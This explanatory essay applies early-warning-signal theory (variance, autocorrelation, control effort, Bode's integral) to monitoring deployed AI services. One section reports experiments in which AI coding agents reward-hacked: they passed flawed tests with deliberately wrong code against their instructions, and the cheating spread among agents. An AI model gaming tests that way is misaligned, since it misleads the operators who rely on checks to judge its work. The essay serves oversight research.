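Dakos found that AC1 rose and variance fell before abrupt shifts in two records of ancient climate, across a range of window lengths and degrees of smoothing. One record covers the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began about 12,800 years ago. The other covers the first appearance of polar ice caps about 34 million years ago, after a long warm era. Both come from a larger set of past climate shifts, in which AC1 always rose but variance showed no consistent trend. The mechanism can't be identified from these records, because shrinking sensitivity, slow tracking and overly flexible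 smoothing would all produce this pattern.

Dakos and three colleagues published the work as *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation as indicators of critical slowing down* (2012), which concludes that variance can fall near a transition, whereas autocorrelation always rose in its analyses. However, a low or falling lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) does not rule out an abrupt change. The thesis itself contains a counterexample, a harvested population whose growth rate fluctuates very strongly. This population has no tipping point without noise, but with strong noise it collapses once harvesting reaches a critical rate. Over 1,000 simulations, both variance and AC1 fell as harvesting approached that rate.

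### A narrowing basin

Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe another way for both indicators to fall that needs only ordinary noise of constant strength. If the two sides of the valley move closer together while the ridge keeps its height, the slopes become steeper, so the ball returns faster and strays less. The ridge is also closer to the ball. Critical speeding up is this fall in variance and autocorrelation while escape from the basin becomes more likely.

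The mathematics takes only a few lines. Let V(x) be the height of the landscape at position x. The ball drifts downhill at a speed equal to the slope V′(x), and random shocks push it around:

dx = −V′(x) dt + σ dW

Now compress the valley horizontally by a factor k greater than 1. The new height at x is V(kx), and its slope is kV′(kx), so

dx = −kV′(kx) dt + σ dW

Measure the position on a stretched scale, y = kx. Multiplying the equation by k gives

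dy = −k²V′(y) dt + kσ dW

Finally, measure time on a faster clock, s = k²t. The drift becomes −V′(y) ds. Random shocks add up with the square root of time, so shocks of strength kσ on the old clock have strength σ on the new one. What remains is the equation of the original valley:

dy = −V′(y) ds + σ dW

Narrowing the valley by a factor of k therefore has the same effect on escapes as speeding up time by a factor of k². If the ball had a 1% chance of escaping within four years, halving the valley's width gives it a 1% chance of escaping within one year.

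On the valley floor, λ is multiplied by k². The variance over time is divided by k², and AC1 also falls. With k = √2, the bank's starting values of λ = 1, variance 0.50 and AC1 0.37 become 2, 0.25 and 0.14, the same values that resulted when engineers doubled the speed of repairs. Checking AC1 therefore doesn't guard against this mechanism, because AC1, like the variance, depends on the shape of the valley floor, while the danger depends on the distance and height of the ridge.

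The ridge's height matters even more than its distance. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for rare escapes, gives the average time to cross the ridge. For a valley whose floor and ridge are equally curved, this time is (2π/λ) exp(2H/σ²), where H is the height of the ridge above the floor. The next table applies the formula to five valleys, with σ² = 1 and time in weeks. The shorter times are rough because the formula is less accurate when escapes are more frequent.

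| Valley | Distance to ridge | Height H | λ | Variance | AC1 | Average time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 18 years |
| Narrower | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 9 years |
| Deeper | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1,300 years |
| Much narrower, lower ridge | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 9 months |
| Narrower, lower ridge | 2.7 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 18 months |

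Three of these valleys have the same variance and the same AC1, but their escape times range from nine months to 1,300 years. The system has become far safer in the deeper valley, so treating its falling variance as a warning would be a false alarm. Titus and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a valley can flatten and narrow at the same time, so that the two effects interfere with each other. In the last row, for example, neither indicator changes, but the escape time falls by more than 90%.

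Titus and colleagues also simulated a species whose members depend on one another to reproduce, so the population dies out once it falls below a threshold. A competitor slowly takes over its territory. The normal population, the threshold and the gap between them all shrink with the territory. In 5,000 simulated populations, the average variance and autocorrelation of the survivors fell by more than half. None survived past time 871, when the gap was about a tenth of its original size. In another 20,000 runs with territories of fixed size, populations in smaller territories collapsed sooner.

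In this simulation's equations, the ridge gets lower in proportion to the territory, as in the fourth row of the table. The lower ridge accounts for most of the added risk, so the simulation is not a clean test of the k² result. This is worse for an operator than pure narrowing, because both indicators improved while the ridge was getting lower.

An AI service could plausibly narrow its basin, though this is again an inference. Suppose the bank replaces twelve people who review the assistant's answers with four who have much better tools. They clear an ordinary backlog faster, so the weekly error rate varies less and its AC1 falls. But a smaller surge of difficult cases can now overload them, and if the errors they miss add to their workload, the bank has moved the ridge closer. Titus and colleagues suggest something similar for power grids and other systems whose parts support one another,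 where each part may fail less often but fewer failures are needed to bring down the whole system.

### Watching the wrong variable

A system can slow down in the textbook way while its operator watches a metric that mostly reflects something else. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* gives a formula for how much of the signal survives. The observed metric Z is a mixture of X, the part of the system that is approaching a tipping point, and Y, an unrelated part that is stable:

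variance of Z = cos²θ × variance of X + sin²θ × variance of Y

The angle θ describes how badly the operator has chosen the metric. At 0° the metric measures only X, and at 90° it doesn't measure X at all. For the paper's kind of tipping point, the variance of X is proportional to 1/√d, where d is how far the slowly changing condition still is from the tipping point. The variance has therefore only doubled when the condition has covered three quarters of the distance.

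Suppose an alarm sounds when the metric's variance is 50% above its starting value. If X supplies all of the variance at the start, the alarm sounds with 44% of the distance left. If X supplies half, 25% is left, and if X supplies a tenth, less than 3% is left. An analyst who ignores Y will also underestimate the danger. If X supplies half of the starting variance, for example, the analyst would calculate that 44% of the distance is left instead of 25%.

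The paper assumes that Y does not change. If Y becomes less variable, the metric's variance can fall throughout X's approach to its tipping point. For example, if X supplies a tenth of the variance at first, and Y's variance then halves while X's doubles, the total falls by 35%, even though X has covered three quarters of the distance to its tipping point. AC1 can help in principle, because the metric's AC1 is the average of X's and Y's, weighted by their variances. If Y has no memory from week to week and X's AC1 rises from 0.37 to 0.61, the metric's AC1 rises from 0.04 to 0.19, but 26 weekly readings are too few to distinguish that rise from chance.

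An AI service could get into this position through ordinary good work. If routine questions about balances produce most of the complaints, and engineers steadily fix the faults behind them, the overall complaint rate will fluctuate less. Over the same months, answers about mortgages, a small part of the traffic, might be becoming harder to correct. The formula is again the only evidence for this.

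Even the right metric can fail to give a warning, depending on which parts of the system the random shocks affect. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review of where the theory applies, describes a model by Boerlijst and colleagues with juvenile fish, adult fish and predators. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse only when the shocks affected juveniles alone, and then only in the count of juveniles. When the same shocks affected all three groups, no count gave a warning.

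Boettiger and colleagues also describe two models in which variance falls before extinction. In one, published by Schreiber in 2003, prey multiply so fast that their numbers swing chaotically, meaning irregularly even without random shocks. As predators take more of the prey, the swings narrow and AC1 rises, until the population dies out at a threshold. The formula σ²/(2λ) does not describe this variance, because the population's own dynamics produce the swings. The other model, by Schreiber and Rudolf, is not chaotic, but its variance also falls before a sudden extinction. In a food chain of three species, by contrast, a small increase in environmental noise wiped out the top predator with no earlier change in any species' variance.

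These results come from equations, so they show what can happen but not how often. AI agents that constantly react to one another, for instance when setting prices, might also produce their own swings. By analogy, narrower swings would not prove that such a group had become safer.

### Flickering and the calm after it

If the shocks are strong compared with the ridge, a system may jump back and forth between its valley and the next several times before it stays in the next one. This behavior, called flickering, can begin far from the tipping point, where recovery from small shocks is still fast. Variance over time is high during flickering because the readings come from two states, and autocorrelation often rises too.

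The best-known field example is disputed. In 2012, Rong Wang and colleagues reported on the remains of diatoms, microscopic algae with glassy shells, in the sediment of Lake Erhai in China. They concluded that the mix of species had changed abruptly around 2001, after 10 to 30 years of flickering. Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, countered that the pattern may come more from how the team processed its data than from the diatoms. The original team defended its work in *Wang et al. reply* (2013). Flickering is well understood in models, but Lake Erhai is not secure evidence that it precedes real transitions.

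When a flickering system settles, the jumps stop and the variance falls. If the system spends a share p of its time in the bad state, and the metric differs by D between the two states, the jumps contribute D²p(1 − p) to the variance, which is the same at p and at 1 − p. For a yes-or-no behaviour, where D is 1, the variance is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 again at p = 0.9. An operator who starts watching at p = 0.5 will therefore see the variance fall by almost two thirds as the bad behaviour rises to p = 0.9.

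The same arithmetic applies to variance across agents or repeated runs. The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2p − 1)², is 0.64 whether an agent's success rate p is 10% or 90%. A plot of p shows the difference. Metrics that don't identify the bad behaviour, such as how often two answers to the same question agree, can mislead, as can metrics that count it as a success.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

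*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence of AI agents converging on a bad behaviour. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round in which it took part. Every agent received a programming problem, and in nearly all cases one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

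Agents based on OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the share p of agents who cheated and, in brackets, the variance across agents, p(1 − p).

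| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% (0.25) | 9% (0.08) | 17% (0.14) |
| 1 | 96% (0.04) | 86% (0.12) | 58% (0.24) |
| 3 | 100% (0.00) | 94% (0.06) | 68% (0.22) |

With gpt-5.6-luna, the variance fell from nearly its maximum to zero because all the agents ended up cheating. Cheating also spread with gpt-5.6-terra, but the variance rose because the share of cheats moved into the middle of the range. An operator could not have told from the variance alone which behaviour was becoming more common.

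The level of the wrong metric would have given no better warning. If a software company had tracked how much of its agents' code passed the visible tests in Vaid's setting, the pass rate would have climbed to 100% and stayed there, because only cheats could pass. This example is an inference, but the automatic "accepted" label in the experiments worked the same way. The label also helped cause the cheating. Most of the first cheats in the teams came from one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

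Returning the agents to honest behaviour was harder than keeping them honest. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat appeared in the record without a label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. This resembles a system with a second stable state, where a small intervention can prevent a shift but not reverse it.

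The comparison has limits, because the new state was only partly in the agents themselves. Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Much of the change therefore disappeared when the conversation ended, which suggests that an operator could reverse it by starting a new one. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

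In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Boettiger and colleagues describe similar behaviour in models of dry landscapes, where a changed patch of vegetation can convert its neighbours. The whole landscape then changes while a typical patch is still far from its own threshold, and no slowing down precedes the change.

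The networks never reached the stage where variance is low. As cheating rose from 11% to 30%, the variance across agents rose from 0.10 to 0.21, so an operator watching for unusually low variance would have seen nothing suspicious. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the cheating ended with the first task.

Vaid's experiments show that some groups of AI agents can settle almost unanimously on a forbidden behaviour within a few rounds. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments were too short to estimate a recovery rate or to show flickering, so we can still only infer that AI systems in use would go through the full sequence of rising variance, takeover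 and calm.

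## Control that keeps a metric steady while the safety margin shrinks

Most operators intervene to keep a metric steady. When the bank's assistant drafts a wrong answer, a filter may block it, another model may rewrite it, or an employee may correct it before the customer sees it. This is feedback control, in which a controller (a program or a team) measures how far an output is from its target and acts to bring it back. The output stays steady until the controller runs out of capacity.

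Suppose the bank's reviewers can correct up to 100 wrong drafts a day, and the daily number of wrong drafts has a standard deviation of 10. If the average is 70, about one wrong answer gets past the reviewers every nine months. That rises to one every 12 days at an average of 80, nearly one a day at 90, and eleven a day at 110. When the average goes from 70 to 80, the reviewers lose a third of their spare capacity, but a weekly chart of wrong answers stays almost empty. A count of corrections would reveal the loss. Control effort is the work that keeps a metric on target, and it includes corrections, filter hits, retries and emergency patches.

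### A steady metric with a hidden limit

Adding a controller to the linear model gives

dx = −(a + g)x dt + σ dW

The recovery rate is λ = a + g, where a is the rate at which the service would recover without help and g is the strength of the correction. The control effort at any moment is gx, and its variance is g²σ²/(2λ).

Suppose the service's own recovery weakens, and the bank strengthens its corrections just enough to keep λ at 2 per week. The table uses σ² = 1 and a maximum control effort of 5 units.

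| Own recovery a | Correction g | Variance of metric | AC1 of metric | Variance of control effort | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | none |
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | none |
| −1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 5.0 |
| −2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 4.00 | 2.5 |

The metric's variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) are the same in every row, so the bank cannot use either as a warning. The AC1 of the control effort does not change either, because the effort is proportional to the deviation. The bank can detect the problem only from the size of the effort, whose variance is 16 times as large in the last row as in the first.

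When a is negative, deviations grow by themselves. This could happen if the assistant saved its answers among the documents it consults, and each uncorrected error led to others. The controller can still hold such a service near its target, but only up to the point of no return in the last column, which is 5 divided by the rate of growth. Beyond that point, the deviation grows faster than the maximum correction can shrink it. Stein (2003), a lecture by an experienced aerospace control engineer, lists as one of the basic facts about unstable systems that a controller makes them stable only near their target. In the last row, the point of no return is five standard deviations away, so the bank's chart could look calm until one large shock arrived. If the controller failed, any deviation would double in about two and a half days.

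### Drones that fly normally with damaged propellers

Real controllers seldom compensate this perfectly, so some of the lost stability shows in their behaviour. The best evidence comes from drone experiments whose full results van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues published in July 2026 in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*. They cut pieces off one propeller at a time and had the drone hover, fly in circles and fly between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. With 30% of a blade missing, the drone consistently lost control and shot upwards. With 15% missing, it occasionally did so during demanding flights. With 10% missing, it followed almost the same path as an undamaged drone.

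The team completed 247 flights of about a minute each with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. For each flight, they calculated the AC1 of the rotor speeds, which the controller constantly adjusts to keep the drone on course. They then calculated the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged flight had a higher AC1 than a randomly chosen undamaged one. This probability was 0.59 for 10% damage and 0.76 for 15%, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

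Both results are statistically clear, but the typical AC1 rose by only about 0.006 and 0.027, from healthy values centred near 0.5. An operator could therefore learn little from one flight with 10% damage, but the pattern is clear across many flights. The figures probably understate the effect of damage because the team analysed only flights that did not end in a crash.

The rotor speeds also revealed a weakness that nobody had introduced on purpose. Damage to a rear rotor raised AC1 more than damage to a front one, most likely because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. Wind also raised AC1, which made 10% damage hard to recognise in outdoor-like conditions. The method needs a healthy drone for comparison and does not show how close a damaged drone is to losing control.

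The cart-and-pole simulations by van Beers and colleagues showed the same contrast between output and effort. When the toppling force doubled from its normal level, the pole's error barely changed, but the AC1 of the motor response rose from 0.74 to 0.79. A second simulation made the cart lighter, which left the controller less time to react. Reducing the cart's mass from 3 kg to 1 kg increased the error by 4% and raised AC1 from 0.70 to 0.75. At 0.2 kg the error was almost seven times its original size, and at 0.1 kg the pole fell in every run. Without measurement noise, the controller could keep the pole upright even at 0.1 kg, so the upright position was still stable, but ordinary noise was enough to push the system out of its basin of attraction.

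Measuring the controller isn't always enough. In van Beers and colleagues' test flights, a drone that had lost about 15% of one rotor's thrust had the same AC1 as a healthy drone when it hovered, and a different AC1 only when it flew figures of eight. With a loss of 21.5%, three of five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly shot upwards out of control. An operator who records control effort only on quiet days could miss a similar loss.

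Operators of AI services can follow the advice to measure control effort as well as output, but they can't easily copy the statistical method. The team analysed 500 readings a second, and each AC1 estimate used 300 readings. An operator with weekly data would need almost six years to collect 300.

### Suppressing some fluctuations amplifies others

Control can also move fluctuations from one timescale to another. The team described earlier changed the assistant's instructions every week to cancel the latest deviation, although the deviations were independent noise. Its corrections doubled the size of swings that reverse every week, left six-week cycles unchanged and roughly halved 12-week cycles. The variance of the weekly readings doubled, but the variance of four-week averages halved, so a manager who saw only the averages would conclude that the team had steadied the service.

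Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, gives the general rule:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of any unstable modes)

The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of a fluctuation at frequency ω with the controller, divided by its size without it. Its logarithm is negative when the controller suppresses the fluctuation (|S(ω)| < 1) and positive when the controller amplifies it (|S(ω)| > 1). If the system is stable without control, this logarithm integrates to zero over all frequencies, so suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. If the system is unstable without control, there must be more amplification than suppression. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can dig out of one place only by piling it up in another.

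According to Grauer's NASA paper *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, this form of the rule applies to linear systems that do not change over time and have one input and one output. The combined response of system and controller must also fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Frazzoli (2011) shows in *Lecture 16* that if it falls off exactly as 1/ω, an extra negative term appears, so a controller can achieve a net reduction. The model in the table above is such a case because its controller reacts instantly, unlike a team that reads a weekly report and then writes a fix.

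A good designer reduces the total variance despite the integral by placing the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare. The drawback then appears only if a disturbance arrives at one of those frequencies, or if the system behaves differently from the designer's model.

Grauer uses an approximate formula, adapted from Stein's analysis of the experimental X-29 aircraft, to show how better performance can reduce the safety margin:

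peak sensitivity = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

Here p is the rate at which the aircraft would diverge without control, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the controller performs well, and Ωₐ is the highest frequency at which it can act reliably. With Stein's values of p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, the peak is 1.73. If the designers raise Ω₁ to 10 so that the controller also suppresses faster disturbances, the peak rises to 2.06 and the stability margin (1 divided by the peak) shrinks from 0.58 to 0.49. Grauer questions Stein's reasons for setting Ωₐ at 40, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but may not describe the aircraft accurately.

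AI services are nonlinear and change over time, so an operator can't use this formula to calculate a service's safety margin. Still, a metric may look steady on one timescale because its fluctuations have moved to another.

### Lakes, fish and grass

Managers of natural resources usually want steady results from year to year. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested the consequences of managing for steadiness in three computer models. In each model, the simulated manager reduced short-term variance, and the ecosystem became easier to push into a worse state.

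The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where too much phosphorus makes algae grow and turns the water murky. The lake is safely clear below a load of 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre per year, and stays murky above 1.84. A simulated sewage plant adjusted its discharge slightly to offset recent shocks. This weakened fluctuations with periods shorter than about six years and strengthened slower ones. As a result, the lake turned murky at a lower phosphorus load than without the adjustments.

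In the second model, a fishery manager adjusted the catch to keep it steady from year to year. This made the fish population collapse at a lower harvest rate. A small rise in the average catch was part of the reason, but it can't be the only one. In another version of the model, the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks and left the harvest rule alone, and the population again collapsed at a lower harvest rate.

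In the third model, cattle graze on land where grass competes with woody plants. Without variance control, the amount of grass declined smoothly and settled near 500 units as the number of cattle grew. When the manager removed woody plants in a way that steadied the grass from year to year, the grass collapsed to zero at a lower number of cattle. The opposite policy, which allowed larger short-term swings but reduced slow ones, kept grass plentiful at every cattle density the team tested.

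Slow swings are more dangerous here because they push an ecosystem in the same direction for several years. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with Bode's integral, but warn that there is no equally complete theory for nonlinear systems such as lakes. The managers in their study also changed the timing of fluctuations. A manager who instead removed the source of the shocks, for instance by permanently reducing pollution, could make the lake both steadier and safer.

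Holding variance down also removes a warning, because rising variance can signal lost resilience, as Carpenter and colleagues point out. Without disturbances, managers learn less about how the ecosystem responds, and the ecosystem may lose its tolerance of stress. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a study of human foragers, also reports a trade-off between lower variance and the range of safe conditions. All of these findings come from models, so they don't show how often steady management has harmed real ecosystems.

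### The volatility paradox

In finance, calm can lead people to use up the safety margin. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov named this the volatility paradox in 2014. In their model, financial firms borrow more relative to their own capital when outside shocks are smaller.

Suppose a firm owns assets worth 100, funded with 10 of its own capital and 90 of debt. After a few calm years, its managers accept only 5 of capital for the same assets. A 5% fall in asset prices, which would once have wiped out half the firm's capital, now wipes out all of it. Firms that lose capital have to sell assets, which lowers prices further and forces other firms to sell too. The market can therefore produce large price swings even when outside shocks are very small.

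This argument holds only if firms can borrow more when markets are calm and their assets are hard to sell quickly without lowering the price. A strict limit on borrowing would weaken the effect. A market can also be calm because the economy is sound, so low volatility alone is poor evidence of a coming crisis. Leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital, is more informative because it measures how much of the margin the firm has used, much as control effort does for a drone.

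The bank could respond to a steady complaint rate in the same way. Its managers might halve the number of reviewers or let the assistant give mortgage advice because nothing has gone wrong for a year. The complaint rate might then stay steady until the next surge of difficult cases. This is an analogy with the financial model, and no study appears to have measured this effect in AI services.

### Control effort in an AI service

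AI services have many layers of control between the model's first attempt and what the customer receives. For each common kind, the table lists a suggested measure of effort and a limit to watch. These suggestions are inferred from the engineering evidence, and nobody appears to have tested them as early warnings for deployed AI.

| Control | Effort to record | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Share of answers blocked or rewritten | Errors that the filter cannot recognise |
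| Retries | Extra attempts per request | Time and computing budget |
| Fallback model | Share of requests it handles | Its own capacity and accuracy |
| Human correction | Corrections, queue length and time per case | Staff hours and attention |
| Patches | Emergency changes per month | Engineers' time and conflicts between patches |

Retries can keep the visible success rate nearly steady while individual attempts fail more often. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability q, and the software retries up to three times. The customer sees a failure only if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability q⁴. If q rises from 5% to 20%, the visible success rate falls only from 99.999% to 99.84%, but the number of retries per 100 requests rises from about 5 to about 25. If the retries also overload the system and cause more failures, this feedback can lead to a tipping point.

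A count of control effort can fall for a good or a bad reason. Reviewers may make fewer corrections because the drafts have improved, or because they have less time to read them. The bank therefore has to record how much of the output its reviewers examine, and how closely, as well as the number of corrections.

### A doubling of code and a flat revert rate

Software development provides the best field data on this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month. The share that reversed an earlier change, a common sign of faulty code, had stayed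 flat or fallen slightly.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work, and its coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

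Together, these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Near the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. None of this was visible in the number of merged pull requests, which the company used as its measure of success.

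This does not prove that the code got worse. The automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as the people they replaced, and He and colleagues interpret the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they point out that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, so less careful review could keep the rate low. They also did not measure whether the revert rate became less variable over time. Their study shows that an outcome metric can stay level while the control behind it changes, but not that the safety margin shrank.

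Other research suggests that the strain on reviewers is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. In interviews and a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. They also said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to report trouble keeping up with the volume and pace.

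One possible reason is that new capacity attracts new work, just as calm markets can lead firms to borrow more. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's automated Copilot reviewer. People submitted more pull requests than in comparable projects at first, but fewer later. Automated accounts submitted more and larger pull requests. The gain in capacity may therefore be smaller than it looks.

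Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The proposal is for laboratories that use AI to develop AI, and its effect on safety is untested. But unlike a count of approvals, the audit would detect a reviewer who approves code without understanding it.

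### When control adds real safety

A different controller can let a system tolerate much more damage before it fails. Van Beers and colleagues flew a similar drone with control software that relies less on the sensors that a damaged propeller disturbs. It could still hover with 55% of a blade missing, though a person had to pilot it, whereas the first drone could not fly stably with 30% missing. The team remarks that better control only shifts the instability to a higher level of damage, but that shift gives the owner more time to notice the damage and replace the propeller.

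Aircraft show both the benefit and the danger of this kind of control. The X-29 is the most unstable fighter-like aircraft ever tested, but with the help of flight computers, its two prototypes made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989, and Stein blames the crash partly on the plane's control system.

More control makes the bank safer if the controls' capacity grows faster than the load, corrections arrive before errors can cause further errors, and engineers use the time gained to fix the causes. Corrections and wrong answers should then both fall, even though the reviewers read as many drafts as before. The bank could check that the reviewers were still paying attention by inserting a few known errors.

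Controls also need to keep working in the conditions that cause the main system to fail. The first drone's software depended on sensors that the damaged propeller shook, so the damage made the software less reliable just when it mattered most. A fallback model that uses the same faulty documents as the bank's main assistant would have a similar weakness, and so would an automated reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

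## Less varied outputs and failures that happen together

An automated reviewer and the model it checks often make the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar text and feedback. The same training also makes one model's answers to a question more alike. This lowers the variance across repeated runs and across users, which looks like better control. It is better control only if the answers are correct, and the variance is just as low when the bank's assistant gives every customer the same wrong answer about overdraft fees.

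### How training narrows a model's answers

Most developers finish a language model with preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that when two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the more typical one, which the original model was already more likely to produce. Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will therefore favour conventional answers.

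The optimisation can then exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write "sorry" or "we apologise", and 60% of people prefer "sorry". The standard method gives

odds of "sorry" = original odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/c)

where c is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With c = 1, the trained model writes "sorry" 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With c = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that such training over-represents the majority view and also removes harmless variation, such as the choice between synonyms.

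A common measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. Its exponential is the effective number of answers. In the example, this number falls from 2 before training to 1.09 after training with c = 0.1.

Reinforcement learning can reduce entropy even when several answers earn the same reward. A model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it, so common answers get more reinforcement than rare ones. If a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time and another 20% of the time, a basic training step raises the first answer's score twice as much as the second's. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this narrowing follows from the training objective, which would explain why it persists despite careful tuning.

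According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, training on example answers can make a model's outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

### When models learn from models

Narrowing can also build up over generations if developers train new models on text from older ones. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect, known as model collapse, in a 2023 preprint and in *Nature* in 2024. Rare cases vanish first because a sample is more likely to miss them. A sample of 10,000 generated texts has a 37% chance of missing something that occurs once in 10,000 texts, but almost no chance of missing something that occurs once in 1,000. A case that drops out of the training data cannot return unless fresh data contains it.

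Suppose the bank trains its next assistant on conversations with the current one, and the new assistant can no longer help customers with a type of fraud that comes up once in 10,000 conversations. Its overall error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can prevent model collapse by adding generated text to the real data instead of replacing it. The spread of AI-written text therefore doesn't make collapse inevitable, because the risk depends on how developers train their models.

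### How similar are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement. The team collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. An embedding model then turned every answer into a list of numbers, and the team used these to calculate a similarity score, which is 1 for identical answers and near 0 for unrelated ones.

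For 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good but different answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original responses from 43 models. Answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Of these pairs, 20–32% exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Much of the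 measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how varied human answers would be. The evidence shows that models repeat themselves and one another, but not that they are less varied than people.

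### Reliably wrong

Less variation across runs means fewer errors only if the answers settle on the right one. For a numerical answer,

mean squared error = bias² + variance

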